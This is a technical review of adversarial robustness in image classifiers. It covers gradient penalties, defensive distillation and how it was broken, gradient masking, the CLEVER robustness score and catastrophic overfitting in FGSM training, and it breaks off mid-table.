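Switching from ReLU to GELU gained 23 points with the penalty but only one point with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to how the penalty is minimised. Gradient descent on the penalty relies on the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the derivative doesn't capture the jump. Gradient descent therefore isn't guaranteed to reduce the penalty. The slope of GELU or SiLU changes gradually, so the derivative does indicate how the input gradient will change.

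Clean accuracy also collapsed to 17% in the ReLU network, so the result means that training failed to produce a good network with small gradients, not that such a network lacks robustness. Training could collapse even on smooth networks without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, which may be another reason for the disappointing results of earlier work.

ReLU does not always prevent the penalty from working. Finlay and Oberman used ReLU networks throughout, and their best penalised CIFAR-10 network kept 41.3% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest of four attacks for each image. The difference may come from how they computed the penalty. They took a short step of length h along the gradient, measured the change in the loss, and penalised

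((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²,

where d is the gradient direction scaled to length one. Because this formula compares the loss at two points, it can register kinks that lie between them, and it avoids differentiating the gradient a second time. Finlay and Oberman point out that it also indirectly penalises curvature. Nobody seems to have tested whether this version would rescue the ReLU network in the ImageNet experiment.

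Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) found that the smoothest activation function is not the best one for adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, they varied how sharply the activation function bends and measured AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary SiLU, and was lower on either side of that range. They trained each setting once, but the same range was best with two architectures and three methods of adversarial training. They explain the result by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so it doesn't show that more curvature with respect to the input improves robustness.

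### Gradients that follow image edges

Robust and standard models also differ in where their gradients are large. On a standard Swin-B, the size of the gradient at each pixel correlates at about −0.44 with edge strength in the image (on a logarithmic scale), so the gradient tends to be largest in flat regions. For both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B, the correlation is +0.57.

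Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern contributes to robustness by training a network to have it. They picked a likely class for each image, computed the gradient of that class's logit, and rewarded a high cosine similarity between the gradient and a map of the image's edges. Because cosine similarity ignores length, this reward does not directly favor small gradients. The resulting network had 76.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.0%, compared with 0% for standard training and 56.1% for adversarial training.

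Training the gradient's direction can thus make a model more robust, and a proxy that uses only the norm does not measure direction. But the experiment does not show that direction improves robustness independently of the gradient's size. Training for alignment could also have made the gradients smaller or the function smoother, and either change could account for some of the gain.

Gradients that follow the edges in an image are not enough to make a network robust. When the reward used the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel, the network learned gradients that followed the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust. In a second variation, the reward used the loss gradient instead of the logit gradient, and training made no progress.

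### Image size and batch normalisation

The ImageNet comparison uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, so differences in resolution should not explain its results. They could explain differences between models with different input sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in randomly initialised networks, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the input dimension, and they found the same growth after training.

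Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that this growth is inherent. They argue that the √d pattern persisted after training in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks because those networks used batch normalisation. This technique rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits and trained small fully connected networks with and without batch normalisation, and with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM with a budget of 0.1.

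| Image width | No batch norm, no weight decay | Batch norm, no weight decay | No batch norm, weight decay | Batch norm and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation lowered robustness at every image size, but removing it did not stop the decline as the images grew. Weight decay stopped the decline between image widths of 56 and 84. With weight decay, a linear classifier's adversarial accuracy at widths up to 112 stayed within about 4% of its value at 28.

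The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The √d theorem covers networks before training, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues themselves found that strong adversarial training removes the dependence on image size. The growth in gradient norms with image size is best understood as resulting from common initialisation and weak regularisation, and a network doesn't have to keep it. But the evidence against this growth comes from enlarged digits and simple networks, so it is unclear how much weight decay would help with detailed photographs.

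Batch normalisation also affects accuracy under noise and under attack differently. Galloway and colleagues compared published versions of four sizes of the VGG network on ImageNet, with and without batch normalisation. The versions with it had 9 to 11 points lower top-5 accuracy under PGD. Under Gaussian noise, their accuracy was almost unchanged for the two smaller networks and 4 to 5 points higher for the two larger ones. For the larger networks, choosing a version by its accuracy under noise would therefore favour the one more vulnerable to PGD.

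### Training images and test images

The average gradient norm also depends on which images are averaged over. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training continued, the norm fell on the training images, which would look like an improvement, but rose on the test images. The gap was wider for larger images. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but it made the network much more vulnerable.

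*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which uses gradient norms to select training images, reports that adversarial training increases the gradient norms of individual images and spreads them out. This seems to contradict the ImageNet comparison, but the networks' different levels of certainty may explain it. A standard network can fit its training images with near certainty, which shrinks their loss gradients through the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. An adversarially trained network is usually less certain, so its loss gradients on the same images can be larger even if its margin changes more slowly with the input. Averaging over held-out images reduces this effect.

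## Small gradients without robustness: defensive distillation and the CLEVER score

A network's loss gradients can shrink without the network becoming more robust. Multiplying all the logits by a constant is enough to cause this, as in the linear example with 3,072 inputs. Defensive distillation, published in 2015, had this effect unintentionally, and its tiny gradients were mistaken for robustness until the summer of 2016.

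### Rescaling the logits

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has margin gradient w and classifies a picture with a margin of 2. Softmax gives the true class a probability p of 0.88, so the norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p)‖w‖ = 0.12‖w‖. The table shows the effect of multiplying both logits by 10 or by 100.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Margin-gradient norm | Margin divided by that norm | Loss-gradient norm |
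|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ‖w‖ | 2/‖w‖ | 0.12‖w‖ |
| 10 | 20 | 10‖w‖ | 2/‖w‖ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸‖w‖ |
| 100 | 200 | 100‖w‖ | 2/‖w‖ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵‖w‖ |

The three classifiers agree on the label of every image, and the distance from any image to the decision boundary is the same in all three. Yet the second looks almost six million times as robust as the first when judged by its loss gradient.

FGSM still fools the second classifier as easily as the first, because it uses only the signs of the gradient entries. It fails on the third, whose computed gradient is exactly zero because networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the picture unchanged. PGD with a random start stays at its starting point, so it only adds uniform noise, which almost never changes the label.

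Rounding can also distort the gradient's direction before it reduces the gradient to zero. At a margin of 20, the true class's probability p differs from one by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small a difference for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent near one. If a program stores p as exactly one, the true class's term, (p − 1)∇z_y, becomes zero and only the wrong class's term remains. The attack then tries to raise the wrong class's logit without also trying to lower the true class's.

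Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax fixes both problems, as does attacking the margin directly, but someone has to suspect a problem before trying either fix.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, started from the same idea as the gradient proxy. Large gradients let small perturbations cause large changes in the output, so a defence should make the gradients smaller. Their method uses a softmax with a temperature T:

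pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, then replaces each training image's label with the probabilities the network outputs for that image. The defender trains a second network with the same architecture on these "soft labels" at the same temperature, and sets its temperature back to 1 before using it.

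The attack used in the test changes a few pixel values by a large amount to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. It uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to choose which values to change, and it fails if 112 changes are not enough. With T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points.

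The gradients shrank even more. Distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images on which the average size of the gradient entries was below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues ran these computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision at around 10⁻³⁸. They reported reductions by factors of up to 10³⁰ and took them as evidence that the network had become smoother.

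Their theoretical argument was that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every derivative of the softmax output smaller. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they added that this needed further formal analysis. The argument is weak because it assumes fixed logits, and training can change them.

### How the result fell apart

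Training with cross-entropy favors confident outputs, and a network whose logits will be divided by 100 can produce them by making the logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average L1 norm of the logit vector on MNIST was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large, so the distilled network is close to the last row of the table above.

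To fix the attack, Carlini and Wagner first divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On distilled networks, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the changes to distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation helped.

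The original attack would fail on a distilled network even if it used gradients of the logits, which do not vanish. Its rule for choosing pixels treats a change in any logit as equally important, although moving a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities. Distilled networks have larger logits, which makes this flaw worse.

In their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the same two researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a chosen class's logit the highest. This attack succeeded on every distilled network and every image they tried. The table gives the average size of the perturbation for a randomly chosen target class.

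| Dataset | Norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distances grew by about 80%. Even so, this is a small gain given that the gradients had shrunk by up to thirty orders of magnitude. The CIFAR-10 distance after distillation, 0.023, is about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255. An untargeted attack would need an even smaller change, because the nearest wrong class is easier to reach than the random target class used here.

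Softmax can make adversarial examples harder to find on undistilled networks too. Carlini and Wagner tried seven attack objectives on MNIST. Minimising the gap between the highest non-target logit and the target logit produced a randomly chosen target class on every image. Minimising the same gap between probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range.

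FGSM fails on distilled networks at first because the gradient is zero, but it still fails after the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. FGSM is a poor way to reach a chosen class even on ordinary networks, where it reached a random target on about half of the images, but softmax saturation evidently does not account for all of distillation's effect.

### Other ways to hide a gradient

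Saturation is only one cause of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on gradients that were useless for an attack. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper sorts the causes into three kinds:

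| Kind of gradient | Cause | How an attacker gets a useful gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with jumps, or numerical instability, makes the gradient missing or wrong | Run the step as it is on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass | Thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10: accuracy from 50% to 0% |
| Stochastic | The defence changes the input or the network at random on each run | Average the gradient over many random draws | Random pruning of activations on CIFAR-10: accuracy down to 0% |
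| Vanishing or exploding | A long computation, such as repeated optimisation, cleans the picture before classification | Change variables to bypass the computation, or approximate it on the backward pass | PixelDefend on CIFAR-10: accuracy from 46% to 9% |

All three examples use an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The replacement on the backward pass is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a defence first applies a function h that barely changes the image, such as rounding or JPEG compression, BPDA treats the derivative of h as 1 and uses the classifier's gradient at h(x) as the gradient of the whole system.

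Gradient masking can also make adversarial training less effective by weakening the attack used in training, as happened with thermometer encoding. This defense replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% accuracy under attack. Under BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which doesn't use the encoding.

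A masked gradient need not be small. In the pruning defence, divisions by numbers close to zero made some gradients explode, so its gradient norm could have suggested extreme fragility. The norm alone can't tell an evaluator whether the gradient is usable. Athalye and colleagues instead list five warning signs, all of which come from running attacks:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck, since it can do anything that a single step can.
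- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access. Adversarial examples made on another network cut the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded network to 67%, when the direct attack had left it at 80%.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some pictures. It could turn any picture into one of another class, so it should always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
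- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Checking for the last sign requires a well-run iterative attack, since a single long FGSM step can overshoot, as it did on three of Rossolini's networks. Athalye and colleagues also warn that the list may miss some cases. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a metric to compare it across networks without designing a custom attack for each one.

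### How CLEVER works

The gradient at one picture can mislead, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured it at many points around the picture. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they used these measurements to build a robustness score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

The Lipschitz constant of a function on a region is the fastest rate at which the function changes between any two points there. For a smooth function on a ball, it equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, in the dual norm. If the margin m has Lipschitz constant L within distance R of the picture, it cannot fall by more than L times the distance travelled. No perturbation smaller than

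min(m/L, R)

can then change the label. This is the ratio of margin to gradient norm from the linear classifier, with the steepest slope in the ball in place of the slope at the picture. The ratio at the picture is an estimate, while m/L is a guarantee, and Weng and colleagues prove it for ReLU networks as well.

The difficulty is finding L, since nobody can check every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. CLEVER estimates it in five steps:

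1. Choose a wrong class and take the margin between it and the predicted class.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball, compute the norm of the margin gradient at each one, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper limit, a, as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the original picture by a. If the result exceeds R, use R as the score.

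For an untargeted score, the procedure runs once for each wrong class and keeps the lowest result. Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. The maxima of large samples can settle into only three families of distributions, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper limit:

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a.

Here b sets the scale and c the shape. The fit lets CLEVER estimate a maximum somewhat above the largest sampled value. The fit passed a standard statistical test for more than 93% of images on every network. This shows that the curve describes the sampled maxima well, but not that a is the true maximum over the ball.

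The CLEVER score is slow to compute. One batch of 1,024 points took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 on the GPU that Weng and colleagues used, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for one image and target class. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

### What the scores showed

The CLEVER score is meant to estimate a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so it should be below the size of any adversarial perturbation that an attack finds. The table compares average L2 CLEVER scores with the average L2 size of the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, both for random target classes.

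| Network | CLEVER score | Perturbation found by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.227 | 2.005 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.340 | 2.240 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.146 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.307 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.103 | 0.303 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |

Defensive distillation raised the CLEVER score by 9% on MNIST and roughly doubled it on CIFAR-10, while the attack's perturbations grew by 12% and 68%, so the score was not misleading. Because CLEVER divides the margin by the norm of the margin gradient, multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the score. Researchers would have avoided most of the confusion over distillation if they had looked at this ratio instead of the gradient of the softmax output.

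The bounded ReLU, an activation function that stops rising above a ceiling, was meant to make networks more robust. On MNIST it doubled the CLEVER score, but the attack needed slightly smaller perturbations than on the ordinary network. The average score, which is meant to be a lower limit on the size of a successful perturbation, was also a third larger than the perturbations the attack had found. This is probably because units above the ceiling have zero slope, which makes many of the sampled gradients too small. This was also the only network whose score depended noticeably on the number of samples.

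The score was also too high for some individual ImageNet images. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the size of the perturbation found by the attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small, but a true lower limit would never exceed the size of a perturbation that succeeds.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM with two colleagues, answered within months that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, takes a vulnerable network and rounds its inputs first with a staircase function:

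h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, the staircase has as many steps as an ordinary 8-bit image, so it hardly affects what the network does. But the staircase is flat except at the jumps, and a random point has no chance of landing exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER would give the network the highest possible score, as if it were constant, although the network is as easy to attack as before.

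A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but enormous. We can make the chance of sampling a point on a ramp as small as we like by narrowing the ramps.

The counterexample is mathematically sound, but it needs a function that no one would build except to defeat the score. For whole images, the ramps must be extremely narrow. CLEVER samples 512,000 points, which on CIFAR-10 contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. For an even chance that none of these values falls on a ramp, the ramps can cover only about 4 parts in 10 billion of the pixel range. If they covered a fifth of it, as in Goodfellow's illustration, about 600 pixel values in every sampled image would fall on a ramp, and the sampled gradients would be far from zero.

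Goodfellow's second argument concerns ordinary networks. A digital computer rounds every number, so every function it computes is either constant or changes in small jumps, and the conditions of the theorem never strictly hold. In practice, sigmoid units can saturate until their slope rounds to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed.

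### The reply, and what is left of the objection

The CLEVER group responded later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that rounding alone does no harm because CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation, not by comparing two rounded outputs. Backpropagation applies each layer's exact derivative formula and rounds only the results. They add that a saturated softmax cannot affect CLEVER because it uses logits. They also say CLEVER is meant for people who know how their own network works, and who can therefore recognize the staircase function and replace its derivative using BPDA.

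The test used a DenseNet-121 and 100 ImageNet images. The average CLEVER score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 after rounding the colours to three bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither defence raised the score, which is correct, because both mask gradients without making the network more robust.

This answers the staircase objection when the evaluator knows that the staircase is there, and it answers the claim that finite precision makes the score meaningless. It does not address the saturation of hidden units, since using logits removes only the final softmax. CLEVER also loses part of its appeal as a score that does not depend on a particular attack, because the evaluator now has to find the masking step and choose a replacement for it, as an attacker would. If training has produced the masking, as Zou and colleagues argue for classifiers trained by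 reinforcement learning, there may be no separate step to replace.

Most importantly, CLEVER remains an estimate, not a bound, despite the reply. Even without a staircase, sampling can miss the steepest slope because nearly all the points fall far from the picture. In 3,072 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5, so practically every sampled point was almost exactly 5 away from the picture, while the attack changed the labels of CIFAR-10 pictures at an average distance of 0.37. The group's reply suggests that random sampling helps CLEVER escape a masked region around the picture. It probably does, but samples that far away provide little information about how steep the margin is on the short path that an attack takes.

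The same paper offers a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the picture itself and estimates the curvature around it by sampling. If b is the norm of that gradient and H the largest curvature in the ball, the margin at distance r is at least m − br − ½Hr². Setting this bound to zero and solving for r gives the safe distance. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average for the runner-up class was 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the original score and 0.101 for the attack. For random targets, the second-order score averaged 0.036 and the original score 0.049. Since H is also estimated by sampling, the second-order score is no more of a guarantee than the original.

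### Certified bounds and sampled estimates

A certified bound and a sampled estimate err in opposite directions. A certificate requires a number U that is proven to be at least as large as every gradient norm in the ball. If U is too large, the distance m/U is shorter than necessary, but there is still no adversarial example within that distance. The largest gradient norm in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum and may be below it, so dividing m by it may give a distance that is too long. Fitting a distribution raises the estimate of the maximum, which makes this error less likely but still possible. Finlay and Oberman's sampled curvature estimates were sometimes too low for the same reason.

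The simplest certificate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If each of 20 layers can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 1.5, the whole network can stretch it by at most 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The network's true maximum is usually much lower because the directions one layer stretches most are rarely the ones the next layer stretches most. The guarantee holds, but the certified distance may be too small to be useful. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

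Researchers therefore still use sampling. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) uses CLEVER as a baseline for ranking models, and others sample during training. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) split a classifier into a network that maps each picture to a vector and a simple rule that classifies the vector. They prove that if the rule tolerates changes of size ε, and the network stretches distances near the picture by at most L, the whole classifier tolerates changes of size ε/L. To keep L small, they add Gaussian noise to the training pictures and penalise the network wherever it stretches the noise too much.

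On MNIST, Khan and colleagues' best model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the models without the constraint collapsed. The theorem would certify this robustness if L held at every point near the image. Training checks L only at sampled points, so they describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

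## Networks trained on FGSM that fail under PGD

Adversarial training can produce misleading gradients if the attack is too weak. A network trained on FGSM examples usually becomes robust at first. Then, often within a single epoch, its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the images, since its PGD accuracy collapses on the training images as well as on new ones.

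### When the collapse happens

FGSM training is attractive because it is fast. Wong and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in about 12 minutes with FGSM, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD. They tested each network using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for both training and testing.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
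|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The first and third networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect failure under PGD. FGSM training can also produce real robustness. On small MNIST networks, where exact verification is feasible, Wong and colleagues proved that 96.8% of test images were safe at a budget of 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

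*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) gives epoch-by-epoch results for one CIFAR-10 run at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been nearly as good an attack as PGD.

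In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding a random start to FGSM training raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, whereas with a random start its accuracy under PGD collapsed to 0.1% at 6/255. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern, but these were single runs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

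Longer training can cause the collapse at smaller budgets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet at 4/255, using FGSM with a random start. It collapsed after epoch 43, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD. The Swin they trained with a gradient penalty instead of attacks did not collapse.

### How the loss surface bends

FGSM training lowers the loss at the end of one full step. The loss at all other points in the budget can rise without affecting the training loss. To see what this allows, let s be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the full budget, and compare two loss curves along that line:

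- straight: L(s) = 0.1 + 0.4s
- bent: L(s) = 0.1 + 0.4s(1 − s) + 20s²(1 − s)

With two classes, the label is wrong once the loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

| Fraction of the FGSM step | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the straight curve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Loss on the bent curve | 0.10 | 1.11 | 2.70 | 2.99 | 0.10 |

Both curves start with the same loss and the same slope, 0.4, so the gradient at the clean image cannot distinguish them. FGSM fails on both, and training on FGSM examples favours the bent curve because its loss at the end of the step is lower. But on the bent curve, the network gives the wrong label from 18% to 97% of the way along the step. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget therefore succeeds on its first step. If it continues, it passes the peak, where the slope changes sign, and then alternates between 1/2 and 3/4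 of the budget.

In a real network, the harmful points may also lie off this line. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten steps broke the network. An attack that stops part-way along the FGSM direction therefore does not always expose the failure.

FGSM also uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label. A network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM can roughly match clean accuracy after the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a similar idea, comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever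 a hidden pattern appears in the input.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM with a perturbation size of 10/255 to train a simple network on CIFAR-10, with a single layer of four small filters. It failed in the same way as the deep networks. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine-grained noise. On a clean image its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU set them to zero. A little random noise pushed nearly half of them above zero, which changed which parts of the image contributed to the gradient. Removing this filter raised the average cosine similarity between clean and noisy gradients from 0.08 to 0.71.

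The same mechanism can make the gradient at the clean image too small. Suppose a filter covers 100 separate patches with equal output weights. It is active on one patch of the clean image, and after noise is added, it is active on that patch and 49 others. The gradient of the network's output is then about seven times (√50) as long at the noisy image as at the clean one, and the cosine between the two gradients is only 0.14 (1/√50). In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

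### Three measures of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure gradient alignment, the average over images and random perturbations of

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is uniform noise from the whole L-infinity box. Jiang and Chen's consistency score uses the same cosine with much fainter noise. In the CIFAR-10 run above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell with it. Alignment had been 0.85 before training began, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it starts at 0.5 or higher in wide single-layer networks with random weights. This helps to explain why FGSM training works at first.

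Gradient alignment requires only one more gradient per image, but it ignores the gradient's length. If the gradient grows tenfold without changing direction, the cosine stays at 1 even though the linear approximation greatly underestimates the loss.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error of that forecast directly. For each image they search the budget for the largest gap between the actual loss and its linear prediction:

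γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|.

If γ is the largest error of the linear forecast within the budget, no perturbation δ in that budget can change the loss by more than |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ. The largest gap between the loss and the forecast is about 2.8 on the bent curve, roughly two thirds of the way along the step, and zero on the straight curve. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. γ was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and 0.1 with four or more. A network that assigns all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear forecast useless. Finding γ requires a separate search, which took 50 steps in their experiments, so it takes about as much computation as an attack.

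Curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. If c is the rise in loss needed to change the label and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the smallest harmful L2 perturbation in this approximation has a length of at least

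(‖∇L‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖∇L‖²) − 1).

As ν approaches zero, the quadratic formula becomes the linear estimate c/‖∇L‖. On both example curves c is 0.59 and the slope is 0.4, so the linear estimate puts the boundary at 1.48 FGSM steps, outside the budget. The bent curve has a second derivative of 39.2 at the clean image. For that curve, the quadratic formula gives a distance of 0.16 steps, and the true distance is 0.18.

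Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute curvature from gradients at two points a finite distance apart. Like Finlay and Oberman's penalty, this can pick up kinks between the points. A few epochs of training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of their CIFAR-10 network. The loss also tends to curve most along its own gradient. The cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Measuring curvature along the gradient therefore captures much of it, though some of the curvature comes from cross-entropy rather than the network's logits.

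### Preventing the collapse

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by giving the network more varied examples, from throughout the box instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples moved to the corners of the box. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety was not necessary.

They argue that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. After a random start and a step of α, clipped to the budget ε, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

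√d · √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3).

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the formula gives random-start perturbations a length of about 7/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for plain FGSM. Shorter perturbations stay closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, while plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping. The formula also fits Wong and colleagues' failed run with a step of 16/255, because at α = 2ε every perturbation ends in a corner and is as long as plain FGSM's.

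Shorter steps leave part of the budget unused, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proposed GradAlign. It adds λ(1 − cos) to the training loss, where cos is the cosine used to define gradient alignment. They compared it with penalties on the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient and on the squared change in the gradient between the clean image and the FGSM image. The second penalty is a version of CURE, the curvature penalty from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

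| Training on CIFAR-10 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
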